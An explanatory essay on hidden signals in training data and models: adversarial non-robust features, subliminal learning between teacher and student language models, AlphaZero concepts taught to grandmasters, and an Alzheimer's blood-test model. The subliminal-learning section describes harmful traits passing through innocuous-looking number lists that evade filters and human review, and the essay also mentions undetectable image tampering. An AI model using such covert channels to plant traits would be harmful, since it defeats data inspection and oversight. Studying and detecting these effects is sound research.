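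Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision, where there is little noise because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Medical images fit this description only partly, because an X-ray is a complicated picture but doesn't show for certain whether the patient drinks beer or will need a new knee in five years. A simple model using only sex, race and clinic might well predict beer drinking as accurately as the network did. If so, we would have good reason to doubt that the network had found anything new in the knee.

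*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds almost all of the near-best small decision trees for a set of data, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. A doctor could discard every tree that depends on the X-ray machine and pick one of the others. For tables of named measurements, that seems clearly better than trusting a network because of its past accuracy. There is not yet an equally good option for raw images, so doctors must rely mostly on tests at other hospitals and on experiments like the marker swap.

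In a Maine Public story that Ocean State Media republished, Schilling said that nobody needs to know why a model flags a card payment as fraud, but he advised more caution with patients. The stakes are different, and a bank also finds out sooner if its model has stopped working, because a customer whose genuine payment is blocked will usually complain the same day. A hospital that predicts knee replacements five years ahead could use a faulty model for years before anyone noticed.

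## Training data that looks wrong or meaningless to people

Nobody could prove which cues the beer network used, because a knee X-ray contains so many. Other researchers avoided this problem by building the training data themselves. They removed whatever a person could learn from, or made it misleading, and then trained a new model on the result. Some used photographs whose labels look wrong, and others used lists of numbers that look random.

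### Photographs with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The change to a photograph can be too faint for people to notice, yet a network that recognised a dog in the original may classify the altered version as a cat.

Researchers had mostly treated such mistakes as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the alterations change real features of the picture, which help to classify ordinary photographs but which people cannot see. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and planes:

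1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs with the correct labels.
2. They picked a new class for each training photograph and altered its pixels slightly, until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They recorded the new class as the label, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
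5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

Anyone looking through the altered collection would think somebody had mixed up the labels. The new network still classified the ordinary photographs far more accurately than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a few broad classes.

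| Labels on the training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (unaltered pictures) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each class replaced by a fixed wrong one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing evidence, although its figures are the lowest. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible animals will call dogs cats in the test too, and get almost everything wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% must therefore come from something other than the visible animals.

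A network trained on the randomly labelled pictures could still learn a little from features people can see. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a visible feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels break the link between this feature and the label. But if the alterations push the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, pictures labelled "cat" will average 0.1 and pictures labelled "dog" −0.1, so a network could learn the feature from that difference. Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, measured this effect and found that it contributed a little to the result for random labels, but found no sign of it in the version with fixed wrong labels.

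### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label *y* is 1 for one class (say, cats) and −1 for the other (dogs). They then distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
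- It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every picture.
- It is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the label on ordinary pictures and an opponent can destroy or reverse the agreement.

An invented example shows how a feature can be very useful, invisible and non-robust at the same time. Suppose the pictures have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Pointed ears indicate a cat and floppy ears a dog, which is correct for 90% of the pictures. The average of *y* · *f*(*x*) for ear shape is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

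The pictures also contain a faint checkerboard with squares of one pixel. In cat pictures, it makes the white squares one step brighter on average and the black squares one step darker. In dog pictures, it does the reverse. Pixels vary by about 20 steps for other reasons, so nobody could see the checkerboard. But a computer can add up the white squares and subtract the black ones. The total averages 10,000 for cats and −10,000 for dogs. If the pixels vary independently, the total's random variation is only about 2,000, so it separates the two classes almost perfectly.

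An attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by two steps can shift this total by 20,000, enough to move it from a value typical of cats to one typical of dogs, while hardly affecting the ears.

| Feature | Average of *y* · *f*(*x*), ordinary pictures | After the worst two-step change |
|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Faint checkerboard | 0.98 | −0.98 |

A network with ordinary training would therefore rely mainly on the checkerboard.

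Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They started with a network trained on adversarial examples, which made it less likely to use features that are easy to reverse. To make each new picture, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until its features inside this network matched those of a given training picture. An ordinary network trained on the new pictures classified ordinary photographs fairly well and resisted some attacks. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. A network's vulnerability to attacks therefore depends partly on its training data and not only on the training method.

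However, the resistance was modest. When Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this part with a stronger attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), only about 12% of the answers in one test were still right.

The theory also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same faint checkerboard, reversing it will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

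### Bugs and artefacts

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to check the work. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each wrote their own version of the wrong-label experiment and got it to work.

But Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain nothing worth learning. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same photographs, still give the right answer. The table compares these with alterations made in the usual way. In both cases, the new label was always the next class in the list.

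| | Usual method | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the examples gives the correct class | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Network trained on the examples gives the next class in the list | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to recognise the animals but give them the wrong names, as a person would have. Nakkiran's alterations exploit a bug peculiar to one network. *Discussion and Author Responses* accepts that such bugs exist, but points out that fixing them would not help against examples that use real features. More recent work, such as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), distinguishes between the two kinds of example.

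Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI objected that the new labels came from a network that had learned from correct ones, so the second network might only be copying the first. In a reply that seems sound, Ilyas and colleagues said that the second network cannot have copied the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. It may have copied the first network's features, they said, but that was their original claim, and copying those features would not help on ordinary photographs unless they were useful there.

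A feature can be useful and still mislead people about the world. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it leaves. The change in pitch reliably indicates movement, but a listener who did not know its cause might think the horn itself was changing its note. The change is an artefact, a regular pattern that arises from how someone observes a thing. Non-robust features could likewise be by-products of how networks process pictures. If so, people might easily misread them at first but use them safely once someone understands their origin.

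Li and colleagues looked for artefacts by checking whether very different methods find the same features. They used three methods that learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. They trained each method on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features and measured how much of its usual accuracy it kept. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the methods kept 79% of their usual accuracy with robust features and 31% with non-robust ones. On a harder collection of pictures, the figures were 67% and 13%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

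This is good evidence that the features are narrow, but it does not show that they are missing from the photographs. Ilyas's networks used them to classify unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues had extracted the features from a network trained with labels, and detecting a faint checkerboard would do little to help a method that fills in missing parts.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these strange-looking features are small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose.

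### Whether people respond to the alterations

People may be somewhat sensitive to the alterations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. They had altered one so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other so that networks would classify it as a truck. Each participant had as much time as they wanted to say which version looked more like a cat in some rounds and more like a truck in others. The right answer depended on the question, so always picking the sharper picture would not have helped.

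When no pixel had changed by more than two steps out of 255, 52% of the 389 participants' choices matched what the networks would have chosen. The figure was 85.3% for a neural network that had not been used to make the alterations. Larger alterations, of up to 16 steps, influenced people more, but people still recognised the omelette as an omelette.

Guessing would have given 50%, so the smallest alterations shifted people's choices only slightly. Since the participants gave only their impressions, people might still learn to do better with practice and feedback, as the ophthalmologists did with retinas.

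Earlier studies disagreed about how far people and networks see the same things in adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often predict a machine's answer, even for pictures that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for things like colour and the choice of possible answers. Veerabadran's experiment is a better test of faint alterations, because the images in the earlier studies were often visibly odd and people could make an educated guess.

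### A preference passed on through numbers

Ilyas's pictures still looked like pictures of something, but Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained a language model on data with no apparent subject. Their study first appeared in 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call this transmission of traits subliminal learning.

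*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers give a language model, the "teacher", a standing instruction such as "You love owls." They then ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for instance, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The "student" is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. The researchers train it further on the remaining lists and then ask it to name its favourite animal.

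According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, student models trained on the output of a teacher model with a preference for owls named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% otherwise. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, and the effect also appeared when the teacher's output was computer code or simple mathematical reasoning instead of lists.

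Harmful traits can also spread this way. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), student models gave harmful answers after training on numbers from a teacher model with harmful tendencies, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The summary adds that the traits studied were simple, and that it is not yet clear how more complex traits might spread.

Attempts to find the preference by reading the data have mostly failed. Feng and colleagues write that people and other language models find little or no trace of it in data of this kind.

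Cloud and colleagues also built a version with a classifier, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits. Nobody trains its extra outputs directly, but they change because they share most of their weights with the digit outputs. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It becomes better at classifying digits even though its training includes no digit images or labels.

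### Why the starting point matters

In the original study, the preference passed from teacher to student mainly when both were built on the same base model, such as GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

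An invented model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its number output is the sum of the two weights, and its owl score is three times the first weight, plus the second weight. Training the teacher to produce a higher owl score raises the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. This raises the owl score by 1.0 and, as a side effect, the number output by 0.4.

The student starts with the same weights and must match the new number output. That output depends equally on both weights, so training raises each by 0.2. The student's owl score therefore rises by 3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, although nobody trained it on owls. If the student were a different model, whose owl score is the first weight minus the second, the same training would leave its owl score unchanged.

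The general argument is short if the changes are small and the training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Write **t** for the change in the teacher's weights and J for the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by J**t**. One training step moves the student's weights by **s** = ηJᵀJ**t**, where η is the size of the step. Therefore

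**t** · **s** = η |J**t**|² ≥ 0

The product of the two changes cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher.

This guarantee is weak because the product may be close to zero and the theorem covers only a single small step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora examined the digit classifier over many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). They found that the student's changes stayed slightly aligned with the digit task throughout, and that this alignment contributed to what the student learned.

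In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a teacher language model to love cats shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction. That shift makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that learns to produce the same numbers learns nearly the same shift, and so picks up the interest in cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Other models represent cats differently, so learning the same numbers does not shift their activity in the same direction.

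### How well the result has held up

Several groups repeated the experiment in 2026 with models whose weights are public. The effect appeared again, but its strength depended heavily on the details of the training. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all the weights, and 87% of the time when they kept the original weights fixed and trained only a very small add-on.

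The add-on uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which many developers choose because it needs less computing power. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA and is strongest with medium-sized add-ons. But Feng and colleagues found that the smallest add-ons produce the strongest effect if the researcher adjusts the learning speed for each size. They also produced the effect in other ways, such as penalising large changes to the weights or using many more number lists. They argue that all these choices favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to match the numbers than thousands of separate adjustments.

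The rule that teacher and student must share a base model turned out to be too strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the data they first learned from. The researchers counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

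| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

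Preferences do pass between different models, but much more weakly. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee a student will not move away from its teacher but does not cover other cases.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the frequencies of the numbers alone could carry the preference, by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In Cloud's original experiments, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. For some models, then, anyone could find a difference by counting how often each number occurs, but they could not tell from the counts that it had anything to do with owls.

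### A signal in the data or in the model

The hidden signal in Ilyas's photographs is mainly a property of the data, since it helps classify unaltered pictures and networks with different designs can learn it. The signal in the number lists comes mainly from one model, whose weights happen to link owls with the number 437. Nothing about owls would otherwise make that number more likely.

The exceptions are Nakkiran's bugs, which are adversarial examples specific to a single network, and Tang's results, which show that number lists can slightly affect unrelated models. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to check a model. Testing a network on held-out photographs with correct labels shows that it learned something real from the mislabelled ones, while testing a student on held-out number lists shows only that it is good at continuing lists. What the student learned about animals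 goes unnoticed unless someone thinks to ask it about them.

Even then, the answer may depend on how they ask. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a standard opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. When the test used the same opening, one student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the opening identified it as Qwen, its real name, the figure was 0.9%. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still put the teacher's animal into their stories.

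People who inspect training data can also miss tampering. By Nakkiran's reasoning, someone could make imperceptible changes to the images in CIFAR-10, keep every label correct, and cause a network trained on them to give a chosen wrong class 43.7% of the time.

Software finds these signals better than people do. SALVE, a method described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), approximately reconstructs the teacher's instruction from the number lists. It works even on lists that barely changed the student, so the lists can contain the information even when a particular student doesn't learn it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) examine the trained student instead, and can identify the preference from its weights in nearly every case.

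## Extracting a model's pattern: chess positions and an Alzheimer's blood test

The researchers who recovered a favourite animal from a language model's weights had planted the preference themselves, so they knew what to look for. Extracting a pattern that a model found on its own is harder, especially if nobody has a name for it. One group tried this with a chess program and taught the results to grandmasters. Two companies tried it with a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood.

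### Concepts as directions

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. A search procedure then uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue.

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, the layer's internal activity. In one of the relevant layers, the list has 16,384 entries. A set of weights, one for each entry, defines a direction in the space of all such lists, and the weighted sum of the entries gives a position's place along that direction. If the sum tends to be higher when a certain idea is present on the board, the weights define a concept direction. Fisher's discriminant uses the same kind of weighted sum, with flower measurements such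 as petal length instead of the network's internal numbers.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts emerged in the network during training. Some of the network's other concepts may have no human counterpart. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold unfamiliar ideas, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

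To find a direction for a known concept, researchers can collect positions that people have labelled. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted concepts that nobody could label, so they used AlphaZero's search instead. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If the preferred line follows a plan, the idea behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line than along an inferior one. (When the plan is to prevent something, the comparison runs the other way.)

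An invented network with three internal numbers shows how this leads to a direction:

| Position | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 1 + number 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Inferior line, after one move | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Inferior line, after two moves | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

No single number of the three is higher for the preferred line both times, but the sum of the first two is. The weights 1, 1 and 0 therefore define a candidate direction.

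In general, write **v** for the weights, and **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ for the internal activity at the same depth in the preferred and inferior lines. The method looks for the **v** with the smallest total size, Σ|*v*ᵢ|, for which

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every depth. Keeping the total small sets most of the weights to zero, so the direction depends on relatively few of the network's numbers. The calculation presumably also requires some minimum gap between the two sides, because otherwise a **v** made up entirely of zeros would satisfy every condition.

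Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The ideas that distinguish them are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Teachable and new

A search that sets thousands of weights to satisfy only a few comparisons can easily find a direction that fits one position but is meaningless in others. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether they could teach each candidate direction to another network.

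They searched for other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one, and split these at random into training and held-out positions. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained it to match AlphaZero's choices on the training positions, then counted how often the two agreed on the held-out ones. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

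Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than those trained on random ones. They also improved more on random test positions, so the selected positions may partly have been better for learning chess in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The researchers next filtered the candidates for novelty. They recorded AlphaZero's internal activity on its own games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which each set of recordings varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from a limited number of these, using each set separately. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the closer match at every number they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than two in every 100 of the original ones.

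A strong player may already know a concept that passes this test, because the test only compares two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to old ones and that novelty is partly a matter of judgement. They asked grandmasters to judge how novel the concepts were.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, so they had to learn from examples alone, as trainee chick sexers did.

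| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn in front of the king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game. The sacrifice would have lost if Black's pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

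Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but they admit it is not clear exactly what its examples have in common. Their graph of how it relates to known concepts links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. This gives some idea of the concept, but nobody could apply it from the description alone.

The scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these results, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain would probably still be statistically significant, but only narrowly.

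The study also had no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson, or who studied random AlphaZero positions in between. The student networks had such a comparison, but the researchers compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier scores. They acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted players to look for stranger moves, but consider this less likely with world champions, who look for such moves anyway.

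The concept applied in every puzzle, so a player who had merely learned to distrust the natural move could have improved. Including positions where the natural move was best would have tested whether the players knew when to use the concept. The study is a promising demonstration that people can learn from AlphaZero's internal activity, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak.

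### DNA fragments in blood

Chess has the advantage that a strong program can check any move. In medicine, the answer has to come from patients.

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a seven-billion-weight model, Pleiades, on human DNA that included such fragments. The training data also included methylation, small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente then built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had a diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

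GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports a success rate of 89% for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when protein tests are added. "Success rate" could mean accuracy or AUC.

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an attempt to find out what the classifier relies on. Staff from Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of AI models, wrote the report with staff from Prima Mente, which Goodfire presents as a customer. Both companies therefore had an interest in the result.

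The researchers began by training small models to predict properties of a DNA fragment from Pleiades's internal activity. These models predicted the fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its place in the genome less well. As with race in X-rays, this shows what information is present in the activity, but not which of it the classifier uses.

Next they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of internal numbers as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents something simpler than the original numbers do. The researchers then calculated how sensitive the Alzheimer's classifier was to each direction. Nine directions accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

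This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most. When they plotted the model's internal activity for fragments of different lengths, it formed a smooth U-shaped curve. They took the bends in the curve as clues to which lengths the model represents most precisely. Some of these lengths matched known biology. For example, 167 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) is about the length that wraps around one protein spool in a cell, plus a short linker. But the report describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so this part is hard to interpret.

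A person could easily measure the length of a DNA fragment. If the classifier uses length, people missed the pattern mainly because there were billions of fragments and few had thought to compare their lengths in this way.

### A simpler classifier

To test the idea, Goodfire and Prima Mente built a classifier that used only fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate features for 81 people, enough for some to match the diagnoses by chance. The researchers therefore drew 100 random resamples of the people and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90% of the resamples. This removes features that depend on a few individuals, but a feature that matches the diagnoses by chance across the whole group can remain.

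The researchers also replaced each person's measurements with their ranks across the 354 regions. If one laboratory's procedure shortened all fragments equally, the ranks would stay the same, but a procedure that affected some regions more than others could still change them.

The final model was a logistic regression. The researchers tested it on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, and built similar models from other properties for comparison.

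| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for length is better than chance, but the intervals are so wide that its lead over methylation could be luck. If about half of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one person from the top of the ranking to the bottom could change the AUC by 0.08.

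The final classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result does seem to rule out a general signal of brain disease, but a classifier that had learned a quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably fail on the Parkinson's samples too.

No independent group appears to have tested this classifier since. Two related studies make the general idea more plausible. Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, examined 1,576 people and found altered fragment patterns in a range of diseases. An archive record for *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports that such patterns detected Alzheimer's among 645 older people, but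 gives no accuracy. The two studies have almost identical group sizes and probably share many participants, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

The idea was also less new than Goodfire's title suggests. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, mentions earlier work that found different fragment patterns in people with Alzheimer's. However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* found almost the same median fragment length in 35 patients (167 base pairs) and 35 healthy people (165). This does not contradict Goodfire's result, because fragments can be shorter in some regions and longer in others without changing the overall median.

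Confounds are a bigger worry because, according to the archive record, fragment sizes change with age, and the OPTIMA participants differed in age from the people in the training data. *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels* (2026), a paper on cancer, distinguishes real changes in fragmentation from laboratory artefacts and suggests that some of the real changes may come from inflammation. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or only a confound.

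### Whether the explanation matches the model

Even if fragment length does indicate Alzheimer's, Pleiades may be using something else. Similarly, a rule about petal length can be true of the irises even if a decision tree sorts them by petal width.

The most direct test is to change the model's internal activity and see what happens to its output. Suppose the last step of a network is a weighted sum **w** · **z**, where **z** is the internal activity. Pushing the activity a distance α along a direction **v** gives

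**w** · (**z** + α**v**) = **w** · **z** + α(**w** · **v**)

If **w** · **v** is zero, the push has no effect on the output, however accurately someone can read a concept from **v**. The researcher should also try pushes of the same length in random directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction may disrupt a network.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, used this kind of intervention on concepts that people had already labelled and checked how AlphaZero's moves changed. This tested the method on familiar ideas, but each of the 13 concepts that the grandmasters studied would need its own test.

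Goodfire describes no such intervention on Pleiades. Its sensitivity calculation predicts the effect of a very small change, and the prediction may be wrong for larger ones. A stronger test would be to delete the nine directions, rerun the classifier and compare the effect with that of deleting nine other directions.

Even then, "length" might be the wrong name for these directions. A longer fragment has room for more methyl tags, so a direction that correlates with length might instead track the number of tags. Researchers could check by trimming fragments on a computer while keeping the proportion of tagged sites the same. Trimming should change the directions' activity if they represent length, and removing tags without changing the length should change it if they represent the number of tags.

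Rebuilding the classifier from the named feature is weaker evidence about the original model. Goodfire calls its simple classifier a distillation of Pleiades, but the researchers seem to have fitted it to the patients' diagnoses rather than to Pleiades's answers. Its AUC of 0.78 therefore suggests that fragment length carries information about the disease, whether or not Pleiades uses it. The researchers would have to compare the two models' scores person by person to show that they work alike. The evidence would be especially strong if both models made the same mistakes, as the instructed beginners and the professional chick sexers did.

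An explanation should also let people predict what happens in new cases. A grandmaster who understands one of AlphaZero's concepts should be able to predict in which new positions AlphaZero will apply it. For the blood test, the researchers could fix the 11 features and their weights, then test them on people from other clinics. With 400 people instead of 25, the confidence interval would be about a quarter as wide. If the AUC stayed at 0.78, the interval would run from roughly 0.73 to 0.83, which would rule out chance but not a confound shared by all the clinics.
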